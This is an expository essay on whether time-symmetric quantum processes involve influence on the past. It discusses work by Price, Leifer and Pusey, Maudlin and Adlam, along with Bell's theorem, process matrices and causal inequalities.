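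The memory a model needs is the smallest amount of information, in bits, that it must store about past symbols to produce the rest with the right probabilities. Thompson and colleagues calculate this for a process they call the heralding coin. In its simplest version, we toss a fair coin repeatedly, write 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and then replace the first 0 in each run of 0s with a 2. For example, 1000110100 becomes 1200112120.

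A model that reads from left to right has to remember only whether the last symbol was a 1. If it was, the next symbol is 1 or 2, and otherwise it is 1 or 0. Reading from right to left is harder. A 0 is followed by 0 or 2, a 2 is always followed by 1, and a 1 can be followed by anything. The model must therefore distinguish three cases, which occur with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2:

| Best model | Left to right | Right to left |
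|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |
| Quantum | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |

A quantum model can save memory by storing the cases as partly overlapping states. Different cases can lead to the same next symbol, so the model doesn't need to keep them completely distinct. Reading from left to right, it uses two states whose inner product is 1/2. Reading from right to left, it uses three states and a different procedure but needs exactly the same memory. Thompson and colleagues prove that these are the best possible quantum models, and that the two directions also need equal memory when the coin is biased.

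A weaker result holds for other processes. Whenever a classical model needs more memory in one direction of time than in the other, a quantum model running in the harder direction needs less memory than the best classical model running in the easier one. This is true even when the extra classical memory can be arbitrarily large.

Thompson and colleagues also describe processes for which a classical model may need arbitrarily large amounts of memory to predict the future but never more than about 1.6 bits to reconstruct the past. So even for classical models, the direction that needs less memory is an unreliable guide to the direction of causation.

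## Do time-symmetric quantum processes involve influence on the past?

The Born rule can support inferences equally well in both directions of time, but this leaves open whether anything about a particle *depends* on a measurement that someone chooses later. If something does, influence runs from later to earlier in a laboratory where entropy is rising as usual. That would be a more serious problem for entropy accounts than a spin echo or a reversed flow of heat, because in those cases the experimenter's action still came before its effects. The low-entropy beginning of the universe might still explain why we can't *use* such influence, but it couldn't give every influence its direction.

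### A photon between two polarisers

Suppose a photon passes through a polarising filter set at 0° and then through another set at 45°. On the textbook account, it is polarised at 0° between the filters, because that is the direction of the filter it has just left. Leifer (2018), in *Time Symmetric Quantum Theory Without Retrocausality?*, describes a film of this process run backwards. The photon leaves the 45° filter already polarised at 0°, the direction of the filter it is about to reach. If everything in the reversed film can really happen, a photon's polarisation can depend on a filter ahead of it. On the textbook account, a photon travelling that way would instead be polarised at 45°. Its chance of passing the next filter is 0.5 in either case, so the statistics are symmetric in time, although the textbook account of the photon's polarisation between the filters is not.

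In *Does Time-Symmetry Imply Retrocausality?*, Price (2010) turns this thought into an argument with explicit assumptions. He replaces the filters with cubes that split light into two channels. If the light is polarised at an angle $\tau$ and the cube is set at $\sigma$, the cube transmits a fraction $\cos^2(\tau-\sigma)$ and reflects the rest. Lena sets the left cube and Rena the right one, but neither controls the channel by which light enters or leaves.

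With ordinary light, Rena has no need to affect the past. If a beam polarised at 30° is on its way to her, her setting only changes how it divides:

| Rena's setting | Straight through | Reflected |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 75% | 25% |
| 30° | 100% | 0% |
| 45° | 93% | 7% |

The outgoing beams adjust to every change she makes, so the incoming beam can stay the same. Lena's situation is the mirror image of this if a demon controls the light entering her cube. Whatever angle she picks, he can set the two incoming beams so that they combine into one polarised at 30°.

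The demon loses this power if he has to send in a single photon by one channel or the other. When Lena sets her cube at 0°, the photon comes out polarised at 0° or 90°, and he can decide only which. If she chooses 20° instead, it comes out at 20° or 110°. She therefore controls the polarisation up to a right angle. Price needs three assumptions to give Rena the same control:

- **Realism.** The photon's polarisation between the cubes is a real property, not just a summary of what somebody knows.
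- **Time symmetry.** A reversed film of everything that exists in the experiment also shows a possible process. So if the photon has a polarisation that matches Lena's cube, it also has one that matches Rena's.
- **Discreteness.** The photon leaves Rena's cube by one channel, and nothing real leaves by the other.

Suppose Rena sets her cube at 45°. The photon on its way to her then has a polarisation of 45° or 135°. If she had chosen 60°, its polarisation would have been 60° or 150°. The outgoing photon can't accommodate the change, because it can only take one channel or the other.

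In this picture the photon has two polarisations at once, one for each cube. Price also describes a simpler model in which the photon carries only two bits, one for the channel it enters by and one for the channel it leaves by. The bits match with probability $\cos^2(\sigma_L-\sigma_R)$, where $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_R$ are the two settings, which reproduces the quantum predictions. The model doesn't treat the usual polarisation as real, but it is still retrocausal, because the probabilities of the bits depend on Rena's setting.

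### The other channel

Many-worlds and Bohmian theories escape the argument by denying Discreteness. In the many-worlds interpretation, the photon leaves Rena's cube by both channels, in different branches. The weights of the branches vary continuously with her setting, just as the intensities of classical beams do, so they can absorb her choice. In Bohm's theory, a particle takes only one channel, but a real wave guides it, and part of that wave goes down the other channel too. (Bohm's theory has difficulty with photons, but the argument works equally well for the spin of an electron.)

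The textbook account gives up time symmetry instead. Price points out that a mirror-image theory, in which the photon always carries the angle of the cube ahead of it, would explain the same results just as well. Only one of the theories would be true, but we couldn't find out which from any experiment of this kind. Another option is to deny that anything real exists between measurements. Nothing would then carry a message from one cube to the other, even though Lena can use the apparatus to send Rena one if she controls both her setting and the input channel.

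Price thinks that even Bohm's followers have no good reason to exclude retrocausality. Normally, Lena's end of the experiment is special because she has a lamp, a source of low entropy, and can choose which channel to light. Suppose we remove the lamp and let heat radiation enter equally through both channels. Bohmians still say that the wave between the cubes depends on Lena's setting but not on Rena's. The theory's equations don't justify this asymmetry, because they are symmetric in time. A convention about the word "cause" doesn't justify it either, because the issue is whether the earlier state is correlated with the later setting, whatever we call the correlation. Price says Bohmians get the asymmetry only by adding an extra assumption about initial conditions.

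This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks the entropy gradient alone rules out such correlations. But the extra assumption is a form of initial independence, which we rely on throughout science, and the lack of a deeper justification for it isn't evidence that photons violate it.

### Doing without a real quantum state

Many physicists would reject Price's Realism. They think a quantum state is more like a probability distribution, which describes our information about a system. The photon's sudden change of polarisation in the reversed film would then be no stranger than a change in what we know.

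Leifer and Pusey (2017), in *Is a time symmetric interpretation of quantum theory possible without retrocausality?*, show that this reply works against Price's own example. They use Robert Spekkens's toy model, in which every particle carries two hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A device with setting 0 reveals the first bit, and a device with setting 1 reveals the second. The preparation and measurement results always agree if the two settings are the same, and agree half the time if they differ. Quantum mechanics predicts the same rates of agreement for polarising cubes set at 0° or 45°. The bits don't depend on either setting, and the model obeys the same rules when run in reverse, so nothing has to influence the past.

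The model fails once we include directions in between. Leifer and Pusey consider a preparation with a setting $x$ and a random result $a$, which correspond to Lena's angle and the demon's choice of channel. A measurement with setting $y$ and result $b$ follows. They allow only preparations whose setting can't by itself send a message forwards. This removes the extra control that experimenters usually have at the start, which Leifer and Pusey attribute to thermodynamics. They then make five assumptions:

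- **Realism.** The system has some definite state $\lambda$ between the preparation and the measurement, and each result has a single definite value.
- **Free choice.** The experimenter can choose $x$ and $y$ in any way.
- **No retrocausality.** Neither $\lambda$ nor $a$ depends on the later setting $y$.
- **Mediation.** Whatever connects the measurement with the preparation goes through $\lambda$.
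- **Time symmetry.** If another experiment has the same statistics with the roles of preparation and measurement swapped, then a reversed film of $\lambda$ in one experiment is a correct account of the other.

The important step is to show that $\lambda$ can't depend on either setting. It doesn't depend on $y$, because $y$ comes later. In the swapped experiment, $x$ comes later, so $\lambda$ doesn't depend on $x$ there. Time symmetry says that $\lambda$ has the same probabilities in both experiments, so

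$$P(\lambda\mid x,y)=P(\lambda).$$

With mediation, it also follows that once $\lambda$ is given, $a$ depends only on $x$ and $b$ depends only on $y$. This limits how strongly the results can be correlated. Quantum mechanics exceeds the limit with one spin that the experimenter prepares up or down along 0° or 90° and then measures along 45° or −45°:

| Preparation | Measurement | Results agree |
|---|---|---|
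| 0° | 45° | 85% |
| 0° | −45° | 85% |
| 90° | 45° | 85% |
| 90° | −45° | 15% |

A run succeeds if the results agree in one of the first three rows or differ in the last. If experimenters use the four combinations equally often, about 85.4 per cent of runs succeed. But if $\lambda$ fixes what each device would show for each of its settings, results that agree in the first three rows must also agree in the last. No value of $\lambda$ can then produce success in all four rows, so the success rate can be at most 75 per cent. The same limit holds if $\lambda$ fixes only probabilities, because that amounts to a mixture of cases in which the results are fixed. Since 85.4 per cent exceeds this limit, at least one of the five assumptions must be false.

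### Maudlin's counterexample

Maudlin (2017) claims in *Time Symmetric Quantum Theory Without Retrocausality* that the theorem is wrong and offers a counterexample. His preparation device can be set at 0° or 30° and shows "up" or "down" at random. It then sends out a particle that carries a record of the setting and the result. The measuring device, which can be set at 0° or −30°, reads the record and produces its own result with the right probabilities. The two results always differ when both settings are 0°. They differ in 75 per cent of runs when only one device is turned by 30°, and in 25 per cent when both are.

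These numbers break the same kind of limit. If turning either device spoils the disagreement in 25 per cent of runs, turning both should spoil it in at most 50 per cent, but in the model the figure is 75 per cent. Maudlin calls this "child's play", because the preparation happens first and information about it can reach the measuring device. He also thinks the equation above is absurd, since a state independent of the preparation's setting couldn't convey anything about the preparation.

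Leifer replies that the model isn't time symmetric in the required sense. Its particle carries a record of the setting of the device it has passed, so in a reversed film it carries a record of the setting of a device it hasn't yet reached. Maudlin instead gives the swapped experiment a new description, in which the particle again carries the setting of whichever device came first. The equation isn't absurd either, because a state can be independent of the setting alone and still carry information forwards. In Spekkens's model, for example, the two bits are equally random whichever setting the experimenter uses, but the setting and the result together reveal one of them.

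Leifer seems right about the theorem, but Maudlin's model is useful because it shows how little we lose by giving up this kind of time symmetry. The model's only fault as physics is that the process it describes looks different in reverse. Bohm's theory and the many-worlds interpretation also violate the assumption, even though their basic laws are time-reversal invariant. In both, the quantum state between the two devices depends on the preparation's setting but not on the measurement's.

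Leifer and Pusey regard this as a deficiency, since it leaves a symmetry in the observable statistics unexplained. But they admit that such a symmetry can be accidental. Suppose people keep knocking plates off a table and bringing replacements from the kitchen. If we record only the number of plates on the table, the record may look the same in either direction of time, even though plates are smashing and none are reassembling. Leifer and Pusey reply that quantum mechanics is different because the symmetry holds for *every* experiment of the restricted kind, not just for a few in which we recorded too little. This makes it less likely that the symmetry is accidental, but doesn't rule it out.

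### Bell's theorem and the route through the past

The limit of 75 per cent is a version of a result that John Bell proved in 1964 about pairs of entangled particles. Some pairs always give the same result when experimenters make the same measurement on both particles, however far apart they are. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen concluded in 1935 that the particles must carry matching properties from their source. Erwin Schrödinger agreed, since he thought it would be "magic" if one measurement directly affected a distant one.

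Bell showed that matching properties aren't enough to explain the correlations when each experimenter can choose between suitable measurements. Let $x$ and $y$ now be the settings of two distant detectors and $\lambda$ the state of the pair when it leaves the source. If neither setting affects the distant result, and $\lambda$ is independent of both settings, the success rate can't exceed 75 per cent. Quantum mechanics again predicts about 85.4 per cent, and experiments have confirmed violations of Bell's limits.

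Most discussions conclude that the distant measurements influence each other in some way. Retrocausal models drop the independence of $\lambda$ instead. One experimenter's choice affects the pair back at the source, and the difference then travels forwards with the other particle to the distant detector. Each part of this zigzag follows the path of a particle, so nothing has to travel faster than light. Adlam (2022), in *Two Roads to Retrocausality*, traces the idea to the French physicist Olivier Costa de Beauregard. (The independence could also fail because something in the past influences both $\lambda$ and the experimenters' choices, which would require no influence on the past.)

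The zigzag is attractive because a path that runs back to the source and forwards again needs no special frame of reference, and relativity provides none. If a measurement instantly changed the state of a distant particle, the change would have to be instant in some particular frame. But the model avoids action at a distance only in the sense that something carries the influence through every place in between. It still violates Bell's condition of locality, which assumes that earlier states don't depend on later settings.

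Price, Peter Evans and Ken Wharton also point out that the correlations between two successive cubes are the same as those between two distant detectors. We explain the correlations between cubes by something the photon carries along its path, so they think we should explain the correlations between detectors in the same way. Adlam replies that we could equally well conclude that nothing carries the influence in either case.

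### Why nobody can use the influence

If a detector's setting changes a particle's earlier state, it is hard to see why nobody can detect the change and learn the setting in advance. The influence must be present in each run but cancel out exactly in everything an experimenter can observe. Two effects of the contraceptive pill on blood clots could happen to cancel out, but in a retrocausal model the cancellation must be exact for every choice of setting.

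Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens made this objection precise. *Hidden-state updates and observable-record composition in retrocausal models* (Weerasinghe, 2026) summarises their result as showing that any classical causal model that reproduces Bell correlations without allowing signals must be fine-tuned, meaning that the strengths of its causal links must take special values so that an influence doesn't show up in the observable statistics. The objection also applies to classical models in which influences travel faster than light, so it doesn't favour those over retrocausal ones, but it weakens the claim that retrocausality gives an especially natural explanation.

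Leifer and Pusey suggest that the cancellation could have a physical cause. In a universe with the same temperature everywhere, nobody could send a signal even to the future, although the laws would allow signals in other conditions. The probabilities would look fine-tuned, but the approach to equilibrium would explain them. Perhaps the processes behind the thermodynamic arrow similarly erase any signal to the past. The entropy gradient would then determine which influences we can use but not which ones exist, which is close to Kutach's view. Leifer and Pusey don't model how this would happen, but they note that such an explanation makes it likely that the cancellation failed somewhere, such as shortly after the Big Bang.

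A symmetry could also prevent signals to the past. In a retrocausal model by the physicist Lawrence Schulman, such signals cancel because a certain function has the same value for an angle and its negative. Adlam considers this better than a brute coincidence, but she is troubled that the cancellation depends on a feature the model could easily have lacked.

Several readings together may reveal the later setting even in a model where no single reading does. In Weerasinghe's example, two hidden bits are equal if a later setting is 0 and opposite if it is 1. Each bit on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so reading just one reveals nothing about the setting, but comparing the two reveals it.

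He then finds a similar problem in a model of Schulman's type. Two weak probes measure the particle's hidden direction before the final measurements, and each gives one of two results with equal probability. In one numerical case, the probes agree in about 51.9 per cent of runs for one later setting and 51.0 per cent for another. With enough runs, an experimenter could learn the setting before anyone chose it. The calculation assumes that the probes leave the source and the hidden direction unchanged, but in the original model every measurement helps to fix the whole history, so adding a probe could change the experiment. The result shows that defenders of the model need to specify what happens when someone probes the particle before the final measurements, but it doesn't refute the model.

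### Two processes, or one law for the whole history

Influence on the past means different things in different retrocausal theories. In what Adlam calls the dynamical picture, one process runs forwards from an initial state, another backwards from a final state, and together they determine what happens in between. In the all-at-once picture, the laws assign probabilities to entire histories. For example, a law might give probability 1 to the histories in which two entangled particles yield the same result under the same measurement. If one measurement comes later, the earlier result depends on the later one as much as the later depends on the earlier, but nothing travels in either direction.

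John Cramer's transactional interpretation is a well-known theory of the dynamical kind. A source sends an "offer wave" forwards in time, possible absorbers send "confirmation waves" back, and one of the resulting transactions becomes actual. Maudlin challenged it with a thought experiment in which a source emits a particle either to the left or to the right with equal probability. One detector is on the right. If it has registered nothing after a certain time, a mechanism swings a second detector round to the left to catch the particle.

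The confirmation wave from the left can exist only if the second detector is there, and the detector is there only if the particle didn't go right. So whenever that wave exists, the particle is certain to arrive on the left, yet the wave's strength implies a probability of one half. The theory treats the absorbers as fixed, but here the position of one absorber depends on the outcome that the waves are supposed to determine. Maudlin concluded that any theory in which the present depends on the future needs something to guarantee that the two are consistent.

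Adlam thinks Maudlin's challenge defeats the dynamical picture but not the all-at-once one. If the initial and final states are independent, the forward process could make an event certain while the backward process makes it impossible. If we choose the two states together to prevent this, they aren't independent, and we may as well let one law select the whole history. She notes that defenders of the transactional interpretation have moved toward the all-at-once picture. Evans treats the whole transaction as fixed at once, and Ruth Kastner places the exchange of waves outside ordinary spacetime. But Adlam acknowledges that her solution is schematic, and that someone still needs to work through Maudlin's example in a detailed all-at-once theory.

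All-at-once laws also make the zigzag less important. In a zigzag model, something carries the influence back to the source and forwards again. Adlam argues that removing the carriers, while keeping the same dependence between the measurements, gives a model that has the same predictions and fits relativity equally well, because neither model contains an instantaneous collapse. Avoiding action at a distance is then no longer much of a reason to accept retrocausality.

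This distinction affects how damaging retrocausality would be for entropy accounts. On the dynamical picture, some causes come after their effects in surroundings where entropy is rising. On the all-at-once picture, the two events depend on each other, and nothing in the fundamental law makes either one the cause. Adlam leaves open whether such dependence counts as causation. If the all-at-once picture is right, quantum processes have no causal direction of their own, rather than one opposite to ours. The direction we see in experiments must then come from something else, which could still be the entropy gradient.

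### An urn full of experiments

Experimenters introduce a direction in time when they choose how an experiment starts. *Taming Entanglement* uses this choice to explain the connection between entangled particles, without assuming a particular account of what happens between the source and the detectors.

Imagine a device that produces pairs of particles in one of two entangled states, chosen at random. If a pair is in the parallel state, the same measurement on both particles always gives the same result. If it is in the antiparallel state, the same measurement always gives opposite results. On each side, a detector chooses at random between two measurements, and different measurements give unrelated results. We write the initial state, the two settings and the two results on a tile, and put the tiles from many runs into an urn. The frequencies are:

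| Tiles in the urn | Same measurement, results agree | Same measurement, results differ | Different measurements, results agree | Different measurements, results differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel only | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Antiparallel only | 0% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Equal mixture | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The mixture contains no correlation between the two sides. We can recover one by drawing tiles and throwing away the antiparallel ones, but this is postselection. Our sorting produces the correlation, just as selecting only dark lamps produces one between blown bulbs and blown fuses. Suppose the seventeenth tile shows the same measurement and the result 0 on both sides. If the left-hand result had been 1, the right-hand result need not have been 1, because the tile might have been antiparallel, in which case we would have thrown it away.

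Now suppose the experimenter produces only parallel pairs. The urn never contains an antiparallel tile, so if the left-hand result had been different, the right-hand one would have been different too. Preselection therefore gives the same frequencies as postselection, but it also creates a counterfactual connection between the results. That connection makes entanglement look like action at a distance. The same procedure works for Bell's stronger correlations, with four initial states instead of two. An equal mixture of all four stays within Bell's limit, but preselecting one of them produces correlations that exceed it.

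Price and Wharton argue that we can preselect because of the Past Hypothesis. In a universe with the same laws but no special beginning, such experiments would occasionally happen by chance. Their initial states would be mixed, and only sorting could reveal the correlations.

As a check, they consider an experiment with the selection at the other end. Two sources each produce an entangled pair. One particle from each pair goes to an outer detector, and the other two meet in a joint measurement with four possible results. If we sort the runs by the joint result, the outer particles show the usual Bell correlations, although they have never met. When the joint measurement happens last, several authors attribute these correlations to the sorting, because a different result at one outer detector could have gone with a different joint result. The statistics match those of an ordinary Bell experiment.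 The difference is that people can choose an initial state but can't choose the result of a joint measurement.

Gary Horowitz and Juan Maldacena provided the missing case in 2004 with a speculative proposal that conditions at the centre of a black hole act like a joint measurement with only one possible result. They wanted to explain how information that falls in could get out again, which sorting alone couldn't achieve. If a restriction on the end of a process can create a real connection between distant particles, it is reasonable to think a restriction on the beginning can too.

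The comparison explains well why identical statistics support different claims about what would have happened, but it explains less about where the correlations come from. Suppose a factory sends one glove of each pair to Paris and the other to Rome, and fills some orders with pairs that match in colour and others with pairs that don't. Mixing the two kinds of order removes the correlation between the cities, and restricting the factory to matching pairs restores it. But we would explain the matching colours by how someone packed the gloves. Price and Wharton accept that a simple classical device can reproduce their first urn. Bell's theorem rules out this kind of explanation for the stronger quantum correlations, and preselection doesn't supply another. Preselection can reveal a relation between the initial state and the two results only if the laws already contain that relation.

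Price and Wharton acknowledge that they don't explain why this structure seems confined to the quantum world, or why the correlations are no stronger than they are. Their proposal also doesn't yet cover every kind of entanglement. One exception is the Hong–Ou–Mandel effect, which produces entanglement without the kind of initial preparation they rely on.

They expect the missing mechanism to be retrocausal. The measurements would influence the initial state if it were free to vary, but because the experimenter has fixed it, they make a difference at the other detector instead. Similarly, in the story where your appointment with Death is certain, your choice of city determines which road he takes. Entropy would then have a very different role from the one Albert gives it. The low-entropy past would redirect our influence on earlier events, not eliminate it. But nobody can test this until someone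 works out the mechanism, and the frequencies in the urn are the same whether or not anything influences the past.

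## Does the ban on contradictions explain why no one can signal to the past?

Even in retrocausal models, nobody can use a later measurement to send a message to the past. This rule has no known exceptions, even for single particles. Adlam (2023), in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Influence Is Not Statistical*, argues that the need to avoid contradictions can explain such a strict rule and that entropy can't.

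Adlam objects to the account of Albert, Kutach and Loewer. Because the rise of entropy is only statistical, she thinks their account implies that we could influence the past a little if we got good enough at manipulating small things. She isn't satisfied by Albert's reply that any such influence would leave no records. Physics gives us many ways to bring about later events but none to bring about earlier ones. To insist that we can bring about earlier events but have lost all the evidence would mean believing in a whole realm of processes that nobody could ever discover.

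### A loop that contradicts itself

Her main argument is about a loop of two channels. Suppose the first carries a bit from noon to one o'clock, and the second carries a bit from one o'clock back to noon. At one o'clock, someone passes the bit unchanged from the first channel into the second. At noon, a machine flips whatever bit arrives through the second channel and puts the result into the first.

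If the machine puts in 0, then 0 comes back and the machine flips it, so it puts in 1. If it puts in 1, it puts in 0. Writing $a$ for the bit that goes in, the loop requires

$$a = 1-a,$$

which is false for both 0 and 1. Adlam argues that if only statistics prevent us from acting on the past, we have some chance, however tiny, of building this loop. But a contradiction can't have a tiny chance of happening. It must have none, so she thinks something stricter than statistics rules the loop out.

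She adapts a list of three ways in which a world could avoid contradictions from John L. Bell, a philosopher and logician (not the physicist who proved Bell's theorem):

1. The world contains no processes from which anyone could build a contradictory loop.
2. Such processes exist, but accidents or changes of mind always prevent the contradiction.
3. The world branches, so that the bit is 0 in one branch and 1 in another.

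Adlam sets branching aside by assuming that every variable has at most one value at each point in space and time.

Something like the second option occurs in studies of time travel. *Reversible time travel with freedom of choice* (Baumeler, Costa and colleagues, 2017) describes a billiard ball that enters a wormhole, comes out earlier and seems bound to knock its younger self off course. Physicists have found a consistent history in every case they have studied. The older ball gives the younger one a soft blow, which sends it through the wormhole at a slightly different angle, and that change in angle is why the blow is soft.

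Adlam doubts that our world works this way in general. If it did, every attempt to build a contradictory loop would fail through some inexplicable coincidence, and we don't observe such coincidences. We fail to build these loops because we know of no process that sends a signal into the past. She therefore chooses the first option based on the evidence, not on logic alone.

### What consistency permits

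Baumeler and colleagues work out which arrangements never lead to a contradiction, whatever people do. In their classical model, each laboratory receives a state, can perform any operation on it and sends out a result. A rule representing the outside world determines what the laboratories receive, given what they send out. The rule is acceptable only if, for every choice of operations, there is at least one consistent set of inputs. Baumeler and colleagues prove that, under an acceptable rule, each choice has exactly one such set.

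With one laboratory and one bit, there are only four possible rules. The table shows which bits the laboratory could consistently receive:

| What the outside world does | If the laboratory passes the bit on | If the laboratory flips the bit |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the bit unchanged | 0 or 1 | None |
| Flips the bit | None | 0 or 1 |
| Always returns 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always returns 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last two rules are acceptable, and under both the laboratory receives the same bit whatever it sends. Consistency therefore explains why nobody can send a message to their own past, provided that people can choose their operations freely and no coincidences prevent them from doing so. *Reversible dynamics with closed time-like curves and freedom of choice*, published in 2020, extends this result to any number of laboratories.

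Two classical laboratories can signal in one direction at most, but that direction could be from the later laboratory to the earlier one. A backward signal would create a contradiction only if signals could also travel forwards between the same laboratories, as ordinary processes nearly always allow. For example, sending lottery numbers to yesterday could create a contradiction because yesterday's events affect today's.

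### Process matrices and causal inequalities

The usual rules of quantum theory can't be applied until we know the order of events. If Alice measures a particle before Bob does, we have to update its state after her result and then calculate the probabilities for his. If they measure different particles, we use a joint state instead. Costa, Rubino and colleagues (2026), in *Indefinite Quantum Causality*, explain how a single formula can cover both cases:

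$$P(a,b)=\mathrm{Tr}\big[(M_a\otimes N_b)^{T}\,W\big].$$

Here $M_a$ describes Alice's operation and its result $a$, $N_b$ does the same for Bob, and the superscript $T$ is a mathematical convention. The process matrix $W$ describes everything outside the two laboratories, such as the initial state and any channel between them. It must give probabilities that are never negative and add up to one, whatever Alice and Bob do.

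A process is compatible with Alice acting first if nothing Bob does can change the probabilities of her results. It is *causally separable* if it is a mixture of a process with Alice first and one with Bob first:

$$W = q\,W_{\text{Alice first}}+(1-q)\,W_{\text{Bob first}}.$$

In such a mixture there is always a definite order, though we may not know it.

In *Quantum correlations with no causal order* (2011), Ognyan Oreshkov, Fabio Costa and Časlav Brukner found a process matrix that isn't a mixture of this kind. They tested it with a game in which Alice and Bob each get a random bit, and a coin toss that only Bob sees decides which of them must guess the other's. Whoever acts first can only guess at random, so in any definite order they win at most

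$$\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac34$$

of the time. Physicists call a limit of this kind a causal inequality. In an even simpler game from *The simplest causal inequalities and their violation* (2015), both players must guess the other's bit in every round, and the limit is one half.

The new process matrix has one term for a channel from Alice to Bob and another for a channel from Bob to Alice. Bob decides which channel works by choosing what to measure. A channel whose term has weight $r$ delivers the right bit with probability $(1+r)/2$. In an equal mixture of the two orders, each weight is 1/2, so Alice and Bob win 75 per cent of the time. In the new matrix, each weight is $1/\sqrt2$, the largest value that doesn't make any probability negative, and they win 85.4 per cent of the time. But Costa and colleagues say this matrix doesn't seem to have a natural physical interpretation.

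Physicists have produced a weaker kind of indefinite order in the laboratory, called the quantum switch. A control qubit determines which of two operations acts first on a particle, and when the qubit is in a superposition, the order is indefinite. In 2018, Goswami and colleagues measured a result 18 standard deviations beyond what any causally separable process allows. However, the switch on its own never violates a causal inequality. According to *Higher-Order Quantum Operations* (2025), such a violation is a stronger condition than a lack of causal separability, because it means that no process with a definite order could reproduce the results, whatever physical theory describes it.

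More recent experiments added an entangled partner to the switch. One measured 1.807 ± 0.010 for a quantity with a related limit of 1.75. But the results of the two operations became definite only at the end of the experiment, by which time ordinary influences could have connected them. In all these tests, the experimenters still prepared the particle first and measured it last.

### Consistent chaining

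Adlam's next premise is that every process known to occur in nature, apart from those that rely on postselection, is *causal*. By this she means that every run fits some definite order of events, so the results never violate a causal inequality. For her, a process is a relation between inputs and outputs whose probabilities stay the same wherever we carry it out and however we combine it with others. It is a signalling process if the output depends on the input, so that for some input $I$ and output $O$,

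$$P(O\mid I)\ne P(O).$$

We can draw an arrow from input to output for each signalling process and connect the arrows wherever one process feeds another. The combined process fits a definite order as long as the arrows never form a loop. In everything we have observed so far, that order is the order of time. So a forward process can feed its output only into other forward processes, which is the rule of consistent chaining.

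The rule doesn't favour either direction of time. If we swap the labels "input" and "output" everywhere, all the arrows reverse and there is still no loop. But if we swap them for just one process in a chain, two outputs will meet, so choosing a direction for one process fixes the direction of everything connected to it.

An agent's decisions are part of the chain, since each takes memories and perceptions as inputs and produces an action. By consistent chaining, that action can be an input only to processes that point in the same direction as the decision. An agent can therefore affect only events that lie in the opposite direction in time from those it remembers. Later decisions also depend on memories of earlier ones, so all the decisions in a person's life point in the same direction.

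Adlam's argument completes Price's account of agents, which explains why we deliberate before we act but not why the effects come after the action. It also leads to a different conclusion about his photon gate. If a device could detect the photon before setting the gate, and could also affect whether the photon had been there, it could create a contradiction by closing the gate only when it detected a photon. So Adlam thinks each device has an objective asymmetry of influence even at this scale, although a device facing the other way in time would have the opposite asymmetry.

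Measurements on entangled particles carry no signals, so the ban on contradictions doesn't restrict them. Adlam suggests that the ban might explain why their statistics seem fine-tuned, since a usable signal between them could help create a contradictory loop.

### Channels that usually work

Real channels make mistakes, and a mistake can make a loop consistent. Adlam considers two channels that each deliver the right bit 99 per cent of the time. A single mistake undoes the flip, so the loop is consistent if exactly one channel fails. If the channels fail independently, the probability of this is

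$$2\times0.99\times0.01=0.0198.$$

But in every loop that exists, exactly one channel must have failed. The chance of even ten consistent loops in a row would normally be about one in $10^{17}$. Over 1,000 loops, each channel would fail about 500 times instead of about 10, and a channel that delivers the right bit only half the time carries no information.

Adlam concludes that these channels are no longer the same processes inside the loop, because a process must keep the same probabilities whatever we combine it with. Using probabilistic processes therefore doesn't avoid the requirement of consistent chaining.

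This argument depends partly on her definition. We could instead say that the channels are good but break down whenever someone connects them in a loop, which is the second of her three ways to avoid a contradiction. Her definition doesn't count such channels as processes, but that doesn't settle whether they exist in nature. The evidence that they don't is that nobody has ever had a backward channel to try.

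### Consistency without an order

Consistency stops guaranteeing an order as soon as there are three laboratories. Baumeler and colleagues give an example based on one by Mateus Araújo and Adrien Feix. In the version with bits, Alice, Bob and Carol send out $x$, $y$ and $z$, and receive

$$a=(1-y)\,z,\qquad b=(1-z)\,x,\qquad c=(1-x)\,y.$$

If Bob sends 0, Alice receives Carol's bit, and Carol receives 0 regardless of what Alice sends. If Bob sends 1, Alice receives 0 regardless of what Carol sends, and Carol receives the opposite of Alice's bit. So Bob controls which way signals travel between Alice and Carol, and Alice and Carol each have the same control over the other two.

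Suppose all three try to create a contradiction by flipping the bit they receive. If Alice received 1, Bob must have sent 0 and Carol must have sent 1. Since Bob flips his bit, he must have received 1, but this happens only if Carol sends 0. So Alice can't have received 1, and the same reasoning applies to Bob and Carol. All three receive 0 and send 1, which satisfies the equations.

In any definite order, someone goes first, and what that person receives can't depend on what the others send. In this example, what each of the three receives does depend on what the others send, yet whatever they do, exactly one result is consistent. The example doesn't need quantum theory, and *Nonclassicality in correlations without causal order* (2023) notes that even deterministic classical processes can violate causal inequalities. Reversible laws don't rule out the example either. Baumeler and colleagues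 prove that any acceptable rule becomes reversible if we add a source of states before all the laboratories and a place to collect states after them.

Adlam accepts that consistent chaining is sufficient but not necessary to prevent contradictions, so she needs another reason why only causal processes seem to occur in nature. Perhaps other kinds occur where quantum theory and gravity are both important, and disappear in ordinary conditions. We might then one day gain some access to the past without being able to change it. Araújo and others have proposed that physical processes must preserve the reversibility of the operations inside them. This requirement excludes many processes that aren't causal, but not the three-laboratory example, which has a reversible quantum version.

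She also questions whether people in these examples are as free as they seem. General relativity has solutions with closed timelike curves, which are paths that always lead forwards but arrive back at an earlier moment. Someone on such a path could write down a bit and carry the paper around it. Each step would be an ordinary local operation, but together they would form a loop that returns the bit unchanged, which the consistency condition forbids. If people must be free to combine steps in this way, processes like the three-laboratory one may be impossible. Consistency would then come closer to requiring a causal order, but only by assuming more freedom than the models do. In a universe with closed timelike curves, consistent chaining also isn't enough to prevent contradictions, since a chain can point forwards at every step and still return to its start.

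### What a defender of entropy can answer

The loop argument assumes that a statistical ban on influencing the past leaves some chance of a contradiction, which a defender of the entropy account can deny. In that account, deterministic laws connect complete states of the world at different times. Each history the laws allow gives every variable one value at each place and time, so any probability distribution over these histories gives contradictions zero probability. Kutach's algebra shows the same thing, since a detour through the past leads back to the same present, never to one with a bit flipped. A world in which somebody gains useful control over the past may be extremely improbable, but it would still be consistent.

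This seems a good reply to the claim that a ban on influence must be as absolute as the ban on contradictions. But it depends on the form of the laws and the absence of closed timelike curves, neither of which comes from entropy.

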